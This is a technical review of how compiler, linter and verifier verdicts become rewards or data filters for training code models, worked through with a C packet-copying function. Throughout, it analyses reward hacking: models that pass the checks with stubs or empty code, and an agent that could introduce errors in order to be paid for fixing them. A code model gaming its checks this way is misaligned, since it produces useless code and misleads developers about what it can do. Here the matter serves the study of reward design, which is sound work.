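# Compilers, static analyzers and memory-safety checkers as reward signals for training code models

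## Checks that need no specification, and how models are trained on them

Language models that write code first learn to predict the next token (a word fragment or symbol) in a large collection of existing programs. In later training, they often write programs of their own, and an automatic check scores each one. This check is usually a set of unit tests, which run the program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the correct ones. A generic check is an automatic check that applies to any program and needs no statement of what the program should do. Examples include checking whether the code compiles and whether a static analyzer, a tool that inspects source code without running it, reports a suspected defect. Researchers use the results to train models, either by rewarding programs that pass or by removing programs that fail from the training data.

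These checks are attractive mainly because they are easier to supply than unit tests, which someone has to write for each task. Jain, Adiole and colleagues (2023), in *Coarse-Tuning Models of Code with Reinforcement Learning Feedback*, thought it unrealistic to expect extensive tests for a wide range of real training code, and proposed a method that needs only a static checker and a body of code. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, similarly argue that tests cover little and take a lot of work to write for each problem, while program analysis needs no task-specific design.

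Generic checks can also take less time to run than tests. In *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation*, Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with five different rewards. For the two models that write code from left to right, training with tests took roughly twice as long as with the fastest rewards (2.06 and 1.93 times), while training with static checking took nearly as little time as the fastest. For the two diffusion models, which refine a whole program in steps, the choice of reward had little effect on training time. Another drawback of tests is that on hard tasks, where most early attempts fail all of them, code that does not parse gets the same zero as code that is nearly right.

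*Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) groups compilers, tests and analyzers as "tool-grounded" rewards, because all of them are deterministic and none changes as the model changes. That is reasonable, but the group contains an important difference in that a test, unlike a compiler, encodes what one particular program should do.

### One function in four versions

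Suppose a prompt asks for a C function that copies the name field of a network packet into the caller's buffer. The packet's first byte gives the length of the name, and the name follows. The function should return that length, or −1 if the packet is malformed or the name does not fit. A correct answer looks like this:

```c
int copy_name(const unsigned char *pkt, size_t pkt_len,
              char *out, size_t out_size)
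{
    if (pkt_len < 1) return -1;
    size_t n = pkt[0];
    if (n > pkt_len - 1 || n >= out_size) return -1;
    memcpy(out, pkt + 1, n);
    out[n] = '\0';
    return (int)n;
}
```

The overflowing version lacks the second `if`. If an attacker sends a length byte of 200 and the buffer holds 16 bytes, the program writes 185 bytes past the end. The wrong-name version keeps both checks but copies from `pkt` instead of `pkt + 1`, so every name has a stray byte in front and is missing its last letter, though all the memory accesses are valid. The last version, whose whole body is `return 0;`, is a stub, a program that passes a generic check because it does almost nothing.

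**Compilers and type checkers.** All four versions compile. In C, this means roughly that the code follows the language's grammar and its types fit together. It does not mean that array accesses stay in bounds. Diffblue's *CProver manual* describes a program that declares an array of ten integers, writes to position 20 and compiles without error. How much the compiler checks depends on the language. Rust's compiler also enforces ownership rules that exclude most memory errors in ordinary code, whereas Python leaves type checking to separate tools such as Mypy. With strict settings, a C compiler would warn that the stub never uses its parameters, but would still compile it.

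A static analyzer checks code against a list of rules and reports each match as an alert that names the rule and the line of code. A pass means that no enabled rule matched, so its value depends on which rules are enabled. *Understanding Python Linters through a Comprehensive and Systematic Empirical Study* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classifies the 1,551 rules of five Python linters, which are light static analyzers. It classes 47% of the rules as best practice and 25% as style, while wrong syntax and contradictory logic together make up less than 10%, so a clean linter report largely shows that the code is tidy.

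Other analyzers follow data through the program. The detector of Yao and colleagues marks user inputs as sources and database calls as sinks, then searches for a path that joins them without a sanitizing step. A similar rule for the packet function would treat the length byte as a source and the size argument of `memcpy` as a sink. It would raise an alert on the overflowing version, which has no comparison between the two. An analyzer without such a rule raises no alert. LLVM's *Clang Static Analyzer* page states that the tool finds only the kinds of bug its developers built it to find. The tool also limits how much checking it does so that it finishes in reasonable time.

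A memory-safety verifier tries to prove that a whole class of memory error cannot occur. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) describes a competition that evaluated 61 verifiers for C programs. In the competition, a program is memory-safe if every pointer dereference (a read or write through a pointer) is valid, every release of memory is valid, and the program never loses track of memory it has allocated.

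CBMC, a verifier for C, translates the program and the property into one logical formula and passes it to a solver. If some input violates the property, CBMC can print the steps that lead to the violation. For the overflowing version, this could be a run with a length byte of 200 and a buffer size of 16. If no such input exists, the result covers every input, which no finite set of tests can do for a function like this.

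That pass depends on the assumptions and settings used. Somebody has to write a harness, a small piece of code that calls the function with arbitrary inputs and states what the verifier may assume about them. For `copy_name`, it would state that `pkt` points to `pkt_len` readable bytes and `out` to `out_size` writable ones. The CBMC quick-start guide mentions assuming that network packets are at most 1,024 bytes long, to keep the problem small enough. In another of the guide's examples, a loop doubles a size until it is large enough, but for some inputs the size overflows to zero and the loop never ends. CBMC reports success when set to follow the loop for four rounds, but reports failure when another option makes it check whether four rounds were enough. Without that option, training would reward code with this bug.

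The harness also determines which code the verifier checks. The stub is memory-safe when checked alone, but a caller that ignores the returned length and prints `out` as a string will read an unfilled buffer, perhaps past its end.

| Version | Compiler | Static analyzer | Memory-safety verifier | Tests with short, ordinary names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | accepts | accepts, barring a false alarm | accepts | accept |
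| Overflowing | accepts | depends on its rules | rejects | accept |
| Wrong name | accepts | accepts | accepts | reject |
| Stub | accepts | accepts | accepts | reject |

As the last column shows, generic checks are worth having because ordinary tests accept the one version that an attacker could exploit. But ordinary tests also reject the two safe but useless versions, which every generic check in the table accepts.

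### Blind spots and false alarms

A checker's blind spot is a class of real defects that it does not report (false negatives). A false alarm is an alert on acceptable code. For example, a crude rule that flags every call to `memcpy` also flags the calls in correct code.

A sound checker misses no violation of the property it covers. *Differentially Testing Soundness and Precision of Program Analyzers* (2018) explains that a sound analysis over-approximates by considering every execution that could happen and often some that could not, which causes false alarms. A complete checker, as *Towards security defect prediction with AI* (2018) uses the term, has no false alarms. Rice's theorem (1953) implies that no algorithm can correctly decide a non-trivial property of program behavior in all cases, so a tool that always gives an answer cannot be both sound and complete for every program.

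Most analyzers that developers use every day are bug-finders, whose makers accept missing some bugs in exchange for speed and fewer false alarms. According to *In Defense of Soundiness*, every known realistic whole-program tool makes deliberately unsound choices. A typical one models most of the language soundly but treats a few awkward features as if they did nothing, such as JavaScript's `eval`, which runs text as code. CBMC can work as a bug-finder or a sound verifier, depending on its settings. For loops with no upper bound, Diffblue recommends it only for bug hunting.

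A false alarm takes a developer a few minutes to read, but in training it repeatedly pushes the model away from good code. When the checker misses a bug, the model is rewarded for bad code. Yao and colleagues made their detector favor soundness, giving up some precision, because they expected this to steer the model toward code that is easier to reason about. Whether that is the right tradeoff probably depends on how often the false alarms flag code the task requires.

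### From verdicts to a trained model

Reinforcement learning is the usual way to train on such verdicts. The model being trained, called the policy, defines a probability distribution over the programs it may write for a prompt. In each round of training, the policy writes a program token by token, a check runs on the program, and a formula converts the verdict into a number called the reward (in the simplest case, 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure). An update then makes the tokens of high-reward programs more probable.

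Many of the experiments use GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which scores each sampled program against the others sampled for the same prompt. *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation* (2026) gives the formula for a program's advantage, the amount by which it beats its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon}$$

In it, $r_i$ is the program's reward, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant to prevent division by zero. PPO, an older method that Jain et al. and Yao et al. both use, relies instead on a second network to estimate the expected reward.

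If the policy samples the four versions of `copy_name` and the memory-safety verifier is the only reward, the overflowing version gets 0 and the correct version, the wrong-name version and the stub each get 1. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the overflowing version gets an advantage of −1.73 and the other three get +0.58 each. The update therefore encourages the stub as strongly as the correct program. Standard GRPO also gives every token of a program the same advantage, so the signal doesn't single out the missing bounds check. *Ockhamareto* (2026) aims to fix this weakness. Once all the sampled programs pass, their advantages are all zero, so a policy that has learned to write stubs gets no push back toward code that copies the name.

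A program can pass a generic check without doing its task, more because of how the check is defined than because of any flaw in the tool. Such a check usually defines acceptable programs by what must not happen. Under the rules in SV-COMP's *Call for Participation*, for example, dereferences are valid if no finite execution contains an invalid one. Even a perfect verifier, with no blind spots or false alarms, would therefore accept a stub that never dereferences a pointer. Jain and colleagues foresaw that a model could "cheat" a compiler by ending the program at once. This is called reward hacking, which means scoring well on a reward without doing the task it was meant to measure. Yao and colleagues, whose main experiments use models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, saw it in early runs that rewarded quality alone, where the model turned to empty code and comments.

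One common restraint is a KL penalty, a term that lowers the reward as the trained model drifts from its starting version. In the form that Jain and colleagues use, each token costs $\beta \log(p_{\text{new}}/p_{\text{old}})$, where the two probabilities come from the trained model and the starting model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. For a reward with this penalty the ideal policy has a known form:

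$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

In the ideal policy, the probability of each program $y$ for the prompt $x$ is its original probability $\pi_0$ multiplied by a factor that depends only on the reward. With a pass-or-fail reward, this factor is the same for all accepted programs, so training doesn't change the odds between an accepted stub and a correct program.

In an invented example, the starting model on an easy task writes the correct version 60% of the time, the overflowing one 30%, the wrong-name version 6% and the stub 4%. With a weak penalty, the overflowing programs almost disappear and the other shares grow in proportion, to about 86% correct, 9% wrong name and 6% stub. The model would look more capable on tests, although the reward did not check names. On a hard task, the starting shares might be 2% correct, 90% overflowing, 4% wrong name and 4% stub.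 The same calculation then gives 20% correct, 40% wrong name and 40% stub.

In this ideal case, the share of correct programs never falls, provided the checker raises no false alarms on them. So if a safety-only reward reduces functional correctness, either the checker raised false alarms or training did not reach the ideal policy. Training can fall far short of that policy because a neural network cannot reweight programs one at a time. Its updates change general tendencies, such as how much code it writes or whether it attempts the copy at all. A model that cannot distinguish its safe copies from its overflowing ones can still raise its reward by attempting fewer copies, but it then produces fewer correct programs as well as fewer unsafe ones.

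## From a checker's verdict to a reward

A compiler returns an exit code and a list of messages, and an analyzer returns a list of alerts, but a training update needs a single number for each program. The formula that produces this number can determine whether training makes a stub more or less probable, even with the same compiler and the same sampled programs.

### One training update

In the `copy_name` example, the policy first samples a group of programs for the prompt. Ouyang and colleagues sampled eight per prompt for their two left-to-right models. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair*, also sampled eight when they trained a 30-billion-parameter model to repair code that had failed to build.

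A script then extracts the code from each response and runs the checker on it. This step can fail even when the code is good, for example because the compiler times out on a busy machine or runs out of memory. Li and colleagues leave samples that fail this way out of the update, so that a good program doesn't get the same zero reward as a broken one.

Next, a formula turns each verdict into a reward, and GRPO turns the rewards into advantages. Suppose six of the eight programs fail to compile, and the other two, a real attempt and the stub `return 0;`, compile. If compiling earns 1 and failing earns 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The real attempt and the stub each get an advantage of +1.73, and the six failures get −0.58 each.

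Finally, the update changes the model's probabilities. Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Dependency-Guided Repository-Level C-to-Rust Translation with Reinforcement Alignment*, give the quantity that GRPO tries to maximize, which is the average over many prompts of

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\bigl(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\bigr)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

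Here $G$ is the number of programs in the group, $A_i$ is a program's advantage, and $\rho_i$ is its probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. Making a program more likely increases the objective if its advantage is positive and decreases it if its advantage is negative. The clip limits how far one batch can move the model. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the value Ouyang and colleagues used for their left-to-right models, raising the probability of a program with a positive advantage by more than 20% doesn't increase the objective any further.

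The last term is the KL penalty, which does not always keep the policy close to the original model. Ouyang and colleagues moved the reference model toward the current policy every 64 steps, so their penalty slowed the policy's drift from the original model more than it limited the total drift.

The update acts on individual tokens, so programs that begin the same way affect one another. Suppose the real attempt and the six failures all begin with the same length check, while the stub begins with `return`. The length check receives one update of +1.73 and six of −0.58, or −1.73 in total, while `return` receives +1.73. The next program is therefore more likely to start as a stub, even though the stub and the real attempt had equal advantages, because the stub compiles every time and only one in seven real attempts in this group does.

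### Pass or fail

The oldest and simplest form is the binary reward. *Compilable Neural Code Generation with Compiler Feedback* (2022) used it for a system called CompCoder, whose authors already noticed that a blank string compiles. A year later Shojaee, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used the same form in PPOCoder for tasks without unit tests:

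$$r = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if the program compiles} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Whether a failure gets −1 or 0 makes no difference with GRPO, which subtracts the mean reward and divides by the standard deviation. This removes any shift or change of scale, so the eight programs above would get the same advantages either way. With PPO, which PPOCoder used, the scale matters because it sets how much the compiler's verdict counts relative to the KL penalty.

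A binary reward is often sparse, meaning that most samples get no reward and the model has little to learn from. If each program fails to compile 75% of the time, independently of the others, every program fails in about 10% of groups of eight. At a failure rate of 95%, this happens in 66% of groups. Every advantage in such a group is zero, so the model learns nothing from the compiler's verdicts. Sparse rewards also occur outside code. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) reports that 18.34% of groups had no reward when training a model to rewrite search queries.

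*NKI-Agent* (2026) reports a real case close to the eight-sample example. The model wrote kernels (small, speed-critical programs) for Amazon's Neuron chips, and about 75% of its programs failed. Over 200 steps of GRPO with a binary reward, the compile rate stayed flat at roughly 10–15%. On a set of 60 tasks, the score fell from 15.0% to 13.3%, a difference of one task, but in another setting it fell from 25.0% to 16.7%. The paper suggests that the reward was too sparse because it did not distinguish code that almost compiles from code that is completely wrong. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, since sparsity alone should leave a model's score about where it started, not lower it.

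### Partial credit

One answer to sparsity is a ladder, which gives a program more reward the further it gets. CodeRL, a system from 2022, set the pattern. *RLTF* (2023) took over its values, as did PPOCoder for tasks that come with unit tests:

$$r = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{compile error} \\ -0.6 & \text{runtime error} \\ -0.3 & \text{runs, but fails a test} \\ +1 & \text{passes all tests} \end{cases}$$

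This helps a model that rarely writes a correct program, because a group with no correct program can still contain different rewards. It does nothing for a group in which all eight programs fail to compile. What it does to the stub depends on how the real attempt turns out. The stub itself always runs without crashing and fails the tests, so it earns −0.3. The advantages for the same eight programs are:

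| Reward | Outcome of the real attempt | Each compile failure | Real attempt | Stub |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | compiles | −0.58 | +1.73 | +1.73 |
| Ladder | passes all tests | −0.50 | +2.49 | +0.54 |
| Ladder | fails a test | −0.58 | +1.73 | +1.73 |
| Ladder | crashes | −0.55 | +1.05 | +2.25 |

If the real attempt is correct, the ladder ranks it well above the stub, although the stub still gains. If the attempt fails a single test, the ladder is no better than the binary reward. If the attempt crashes, the stub gets more than twice the attempt's advantage. The ladder therefore favors stubs most on tasks the model finds hard, because real attempts at those tasks often crash and stubs never do.

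The size of the gaps between rewards also matters. In a group with six compile failures, one correct program and one stub, the stub gains probability only if its reward is above the group's mean. To be above the mean, its reward must be more than one seventh (about 14%) of the way from the reward for a compile failure to the reward for a correct program. Under CodeRL's rewards, the stub is 35% of the way, well above that threshold.

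Later designs differ widely on this point. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) gives a Python program 0.2 if it parses, 0.4 if it also runs without an error and 0.6 if it also prints anything. The remaining 0.4 depends on how many tests it passes, so a program that only prints a zero gets 60% of the full reward even if it passes none. *AMDKernelVault* (2026) gives a kernel 0.4 for compiling, 1.0 more for correct results and up to 1.5 more for speed. A stub that compiles therefore gets 29% of the reward for a correct kernel that is no faster than the reference.

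*RLPF* (2026) uses much smaller steps: −0.05 if the response contains no program, 0 if the program does not compile, +0.05 if it crashes and +0.10 if it gives a wrong answer. If the reward for a correct program were 1, the stub in the group above would get an advantage of −0.11 and become less likely. But small steps only have this effect when the group contains a correct program. If the best programs in the group all give wrong answers, standard GRPO divides the small differences in reward by a similarly small standard deviation, so six compile failures and two wrong answers again get advantages of −0.58 and +1.73.

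Another variant gives credit for each test passed. *MA-RLHF* (2024) replaces CodeRL's top two reward levels with −0.3 + 1.3 × (the share of tests passed). A nearly correct program then gets a higher reward than a stub that passes no tests, though a stub that always returns the same value may pass a test or two by luck.

Li and colleagues tested whether giving credit for merely compiling helps. Their reward is 0 for a repair that does not compile, 0.5 for one that only compiles, and 1 for one that compiles and that another language model judges to do the same thing as the developer's fix. Starting from the same partly trained model, they trained one copy with this reward and another with a version that gave 0 to repairs that only compiled. At the end, 48.0% of repairs were correct with partial credit and 47.5% without it, a difference of two tasks out of 400. The share that compiled was 86.3%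 with partial credit and 84.3% without it. Partial credit therefore made little difference to correctness in this experiment, perhaps because the model could already solve nearly half the tasks, so fewer groups of attempts had no correct repair.

### When "compiler feedback" means tests

The two lower reward levels in CodeRL, for compile errors and crashes, rely on nearly generic checks. These checks apply to any program, although checking for crashes requires an input to run the program on. The upper two levels need tests that specify the correct output. Many papers nevertheless call all four levels "compiler feedback", so their results are easy to mistake for evidence about compilers.

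*StepCoder* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) has "compiler feedback" in its subtitle, but it uses the CodeRL reward ladder and describes the feedback as coming "from unit tests". On a set of programming problems called APPS+, its method raised the share that a 6.7-billion-parameter model solved on its first try from 29.2% to 36.1%, compared with 31.7% for ordinary PPO. Part of the gain came from a curriculum in which the model first completes only the end of a reference solution, then gradually writes more of the program itself. The experiment therefore provides evidence about tests and curricula, but hardly any about how much a model can learn from a compiler alone.

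Other papers use the term the same way. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Programming Language Sandbox for LLMs*, get their "compiler feedback" by sending a program and its unit tests to an isolated machine that compiles and runs it. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Process-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, train a separate model to score code line by line. They make its training data by having another language model rewrite one line of a correct program, and they count the new line as good if the program still passes every test. They also describe this as using compiler feedback. PPOCoder uses "compiler signal" for both the binary reward and the ladder, depending on whether the task has tests.

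PPOCoder reports that the compiler signal alone is too sparse, so it adds a score for how much of the reference solution's structure appears in the program. A stub scores low because it shares little structure with a full solution. But the score requires a correct solution for every task, which is at least as much as tests require.

### Counting errors and alerts

A compiler reports more than success or failure, and a reward can use the number of errors without any tests or reference solution. For the part of their reward that covers compilation, Feng and colleagues use

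$$r = \frac{1}{1 + N_{\text{err}}}$$

where $N_{\text{err}}$ is the number of errors that the Rust compiler reports. A program with no errors earns 1, with one error 0.5 and with nine errors 0.1. Removing the last error is therefore worth more than removing all the others together. They add a second term of equal weight for function, based on tests or on similarity to a reference.

If the six failures in the example have 1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and 9 errors and the reward depends only on the error count, the two programs that compile get +1.58 each. The two with one error get +0.06 each, and the one with nine gets −1.16. Even if all eight programs failed, the update could still favor those with fewer errors, which neither the binary reward nor the ladder can do. However, the stub still ties for the highest value because it compiles.

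An error count is also only a rough measure of how close a program is to working. Compilers often stop after a syntax error without checking types, so a program with one missing bracket and a dozen type errors may produce a single error, while a better program with three type errors produces three. Deleting difficult code also reduces the count, whether or not the task requires that code, so the formula rewards writing less even before the model has learned to write a complete stub.

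For a static analyzer, the usual counterpart is a penalty for each alert:

$$r = -\sum_k w_k\, n_k$$

where $n_k$ is the number of alerts of type $k$ and $w_k$ is how serious that type is. The highest possible reward is zero, and an empty program gets it. Extra code can add alerts but seldom removes any, so a real attempt can at best tie with a stub. If the analyzer has a crude rule against `memcpy`, the correct `copy_name` scores below `return 0;`. With a binary compile reward, the two would at least be equal.

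Dividing by the length of the program makes this less severe. Ouyang and colleagues take the score from 0 to 10 that Pylint, a Python linter, gives each program, and divide it by 10. By default, Pylint computes this score as

$$10 - 10 \times \frac{5 \times \text{errors} + \text{other alerts}}{\text{statements}}$$

with a minimum of zero. A long program can therefore have a few alerts and still score well, and a careless two-line stub can score zero. But a stub with the documentation that Pylint expects and no unused arguments still scores 10. Padding becomes profitable too, because harmless extra statements dilute the alerts. Ouyang and colleagues run Pylint only on code that parses, since its results are unreliable on code that does not. They also fix its version and rules, so that the same program earns the same reward throughout training.

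*PurpCode* (2025) reports that models trained with a binary security reward learned that writing no code is always "secure". The reward was then changed to give full credit only if a response contains code and the code is secure. A refusal gets 0.8, because the model should refuse some malicious requests and because refusing is better than writing vulnerable code. An empty answer no longer earns full credit, but a stub still would, because it is code.

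### Rewarding each step of an agent

Many coding models now work as agents that read files, edit them and run tools over many steps. A single reward at the end gives little information about which edits helped. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Programming Language Correction* (2018) was an early attempt to reward individual steps. Its agent moved through a broken program and received a small reward for any edit that fixed at least one compiler error, a small penalty for every step and a larger penalty for every edit.

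A reward for each error removed has an obvious weakness, which is that an agent could introduce errors in order to remove them again. Zhang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Compiler and Language Server Feedback*, uses a standard remedy. The method, RLCSF, gets its information from compilers and from language servers, the programs that show errors and find definitions in a code editor. It first gives each state of the code a score, called a potential:

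$$\Phi_t = -w_D D_t + w_S S_t + w_A A_t$$

$D_t$ is the number of diagnostics (errors and warnings) after step $t$. $S_t$ measures whether an edit is ready to apply safely, and $A_t$ measures how confidently the tool has found the piece of code the agent means. Both run from 0 to 1, and the weights $w$ are never negative. The reward for a step is the change in potential, minus a penalty if the tool reports a failure ($E_t = 1$):

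$$r_t = \gamma\,\Phi_t - \Phi_{t-1} - w_E E_t$$

where $\gamma$, at most 1, discounts later rewards. In Zhang's example, with $\gamma = 1$ and weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, an agent renames a function. The diagnostics fall from 5 to 2, the safety score rises from 0 to 1 and the confidence rises from 0.70 to 0.94. The reward is 0.5 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.24 = 1.924. An edit that changes none of these and causes a conflict gets −0.5.

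With $\gamma = 1$ and no tool failures, the rewards over a whole session add up to the final potential minus the initial one, so an agent gains nothing overall by breaking something and repairing it. But RLCSF normally ignores the change in diagnostics on a step where the agent switches from checking one file to another. An agent could therefore introduce an error without a penalty as it switches, then be rewarded for fixing it.

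Zhang also proves that a step never gets a negative reward if the diagnostics do not increase, the safety and confidence scores do not fall, the tool reports no failure, the checked part of the code stays the same and $\gamma = 1$. Under these conditions, every term in the sum is zero or positive. The result requires $\gamma = 1$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a step that changes nothing in clean code with full safety and confidence scores gets 0.99 × 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.005.

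The result guarantees that the reward will not penalize an edit that improves all three measures. It does not show that an edit with a positive reward is good, or that training on the reward produces a better agent. For example, if the other scores stay the same, deleting a function that causes all five diagnostics meets every condition and receives a reward of 2.5.

Zhang intends this reward to be added to a reward for completing the task, but adding the two does not remove the problem. If completing the task earns 1, a working fix that leaves three of the five diagnostics earns 2 in total, less than the deletion earns. A well-known theorem shows that adding a potential-based reward does not change which behavior is best. For sessions that end, however, the theorem requires the potential to have the same value at every ending, and RLCSF's formula does not reset the potential to a common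 value.

The paper contains no training experiment, so it is unknown whether the method helps in practice. The closest evidence comes from Li and colleagues, who gave more weight to the useful steps within each repair. With the same partly trained model as the starting point, this weighting raised the share of correct repairs from 48% to 53% and cut the average number of steps from 23.5 to 17.0. But a strong language model scored the steps using the developer's fix as a guide, so the gain does not show that counting diagnostics would work as well.

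## Filtering training data with compilers and analyzers

A checker can also influence training without a reward formula. A developer runs it over a set of programs, discards those that fail and trains the model to predict the rest token by token, as in ordinary pretraining. Some developers filter human-written code this way, keeping only files that parse or that score well with a linter. Others have a model write many programs, keep those that pass and train the same model on them, which is called rejection sampling. Developers can also use a checker to build preference pairs, in which a clean program is preferred to a flagged one written for the same prompt.

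### Why a filter acts like a reward

Let $c(y)$ be 1 if program $y$ passes the check and 0 if it fails. If the original programs follow the distribution $\pi_0$, the programs that survive the filter follow

$$\pi_{\text{kept}}(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\,c(y)}{Z}$$

where $Z$ is the share of programs that pass. This is the old distribution restricted to passing programs and scaled up so that the probabilities again add up to 1. It is also the limit of the ideal policy for a pass-or-fail reward as the KL penalty becomes very weak. On the easy `copy_name` task, filtering with the memory-safety verifier therefore gives the same mix of correct, wrong-name and stub programs as the reward did.

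The formula also implies that one round of filtering can multiply the share of any kind of program by at most $1/Z$, so a filter that keeps half of the programs can at most double the share of stubs.

Filtering removes failing programs, so the model trains only on code that passes. GRPO also uses the failing programs, making their tokens less likely.

### What happens over several rounds

Suppose 90% of a model's programs are real attempts, which compile 20% of the time, and 10% are stubs, which always compile. Out of 100 programs, the filter keeps 18 real attempts and 10 stubs, so stubs make up 36% of the kept data. If the model learns this new mix but its real attempts still compile only 20% of the time, each further round multiplies the ratio of stubs to real attempts by five:

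| | Stubs | All programs that compile | Real attempts that compile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10% | 28% | 18% |
| After one round | 36% | 49% | 13% |
| After two rounds | 74% | 79% | 5% |
| After three rounds | 93% | 95% | 1% |

The model now almost never writes a real program that compiles, but a developer who tracked only the compile rate would see it rise from 28% to 95%.

The fixed 20% compile rate for real attempts is a pessimistic assumption. If the model learned the distribution of the kept samples exactly, everything it wrote after the first round would compile, so later rounds would remove nothing and stubs would stay at 36%. Real training probably falls between these two cases. For example, if the first round raised the compile rate of real attempts to 60%, stubs would reach 48% after the second round instead of 74%.

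Filtering also skews the data toward easy tasks. If a model writes 100 programs for each of two tasks, and 80 pass on the easy one and 5 on the hard one, 94% of the kept programs come from the easy task. Keeping the same number of programs per task avoids this, as long as each task has some that pass.

Real pipelines usually drift much less than in the table. Many filter only once, and many start from code that people wrote for a purpose, which contains few stubs and mostly passes. If 1% of the files are stubs and two thirds of the other files pass, one round raises the share of stubs only to about 1.5%. Developers can add filters that target stubs directly. A minimum length removes `return 0;` but also some good short functions, and unit tests remove nearly all stubs where tests exist.

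### Cleaning code that people wrote

It is hard to find out how much a syntax check or linter contributes to a pretraining dataset. *Bridging Generation and Training* (2026), a review of data quality in code models, notes that the developers of The Stack v2, a large public code collection, describe several filtering stages but don't isolate the effect of each.

An exception is SwallowCode, a Python dataset that Fujii, Tajima and colleagues (2025) built from The Stack v2 in *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code*. They first dropped files that Python could not compile, which cut about 41 million files to 37 million, and then files that scored below 7 out of 10 with Pylint, which left 24.1 million. At each stage they continued pretraining Llama-3.1-8B on 50 billion tokens, of which 8 billion were the code being tested, so each model was trained on the same amount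 of code regardless of how much the filter had removed.

The table gives the percentage of HumanEval and HumanEval+ problems solved at the end of training. HumanEval is a set of 164 Python problems with unit tests, and HumanEval+ has more tests for the same problems.

| Training code | HumanEval | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 36.9 | 31.4 |
| Syntax check | 37.9 | 31.1 |
| Syntax check and Pylint | 39.5 | 33.2 |
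| Both filters, then rewriting for style | 48.6 | 41.1 |
| The same, then rewriting for completeness and efficiency | 54.0 | 48.1 |

The syntax check made no clear difference, since one score rose by a point and the other fell slightly. Filtering with Pylint added about two points on each benchmark, a gain that is small but probably real. Two points is only around three problems, and scores moved by a point or two between checkpoints of the same run, but the Pylint-filtered model was ahead at the last four of the five checkpoints.

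Rewriting helped far more, adding about 15 points on each benchmark. A 70-billion-parameter model rewrote the code, so some of the gain may come from programming knowledge transferred from that model rather than from cleaner code. The filters' main advantage is that they are cheaper to run. They use ordinary processors, while Fujii and colleagues estimate that the first rewriting stage took 23,703 hours on H100 graphics processors.

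SwallowCode also shows how stubs get through a linter. Some Python files were mostly comments and did almost nothing, so Fujii and colleagues lowered each file's Pylint score in proportion to its share of comments. This penalty does not catch a short function that only returns a constant. After the first rewriting stage, they still found trivial code, such as programs that only print constants, and prompted the rewriting model to turn it into something more useful.

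Rewriting the code for style lowered scores on MBPP, another set of Python problems, by about 10 points. Many MBPP tasks require function names such as `is_Power_Of_Two`, but the model had learned to write names in the standard lowercase style, so the tests could not find its functions. Fujii and colleagues left MBPP out of their evaluation because they thought these mismatches hid the model's real ability. That is fair if the aim is to measure programming ability, but a user who asks for a particular name still gets the wrong one. Their Pylint filter could not have caused this, because they had switched off its naming rule.

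These scores measure only whether programs work. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving generated code, finds that large pretraining projects generally also report only functional benchmarks, even though they filter for properties close to readability.

In *Quality In, Quality Out*, Improta, Tufano and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two copies of the 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder model to write Python functions from descriptions. One copy trained on 4.41 million functions. The other trained on the 4.16 million left after the researchers removed those that Semgrep, an analyzer that matches patterns in source code, flagged or could not parse. Both copies then wrote functions from the same 551,641 descriptions.

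| | Full data | Filtered data |
|---|---|---|
| Functions with an alert | 5.85% | 2.16% |
| Functions with a syntax error | 7.13% | 6.68% |
| HumanEval problems solved | 51% | 50% |

The filter cut the share of flagged functions by 63% with no significant loss on HumanEval. Syntax errors hardly changed, perhaps because most of them were the model's own errors rather than patterns learned from the data. That would also explain why filtering works well on patterns such as the use of MD5, an outdated hash function. In one example, the first model used MD5 and the second used SHA-256, and both functions met the prompt's requirements.

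However, the overall drop in alerts overstates the gain in security, because most of the alerts concerned maintainability or good practice, such as leaving the parentheses off a method call. In the paper's totals, alerts of all kinds fell by 69%, from about 73,000 to 22,000, while security alerts fell by about 45%, from roughly 5,000 to 2,800.

The study also used Semgrep to evaluate the results, so the model may partly have learned to avoid the patterns in Semgrep's 686 rules. Improta and colleagues checked 400 alerts by hand and found 97.75% correct, which suggests few false alarms but doesn't show how many defects Semgrep missed. The filter also could do little to increase the share of stubs. It kept 94% of the functions, so it could raise the share of any kind of function by at most about 6%, and the researchers had already removed functions whose body was only `pass`, Python's placeholder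 for missing code.

### Keeping only repairs that the analyzer accepts

Human-written code contains few examples of certain defects and their fixes, so some researchers have a strong model write more examples. For a method called Secure-Instruct, Li (2025) checks synthetic training examples with two analyzers, SonarQube and CodeQL, so that people don't have to review them.

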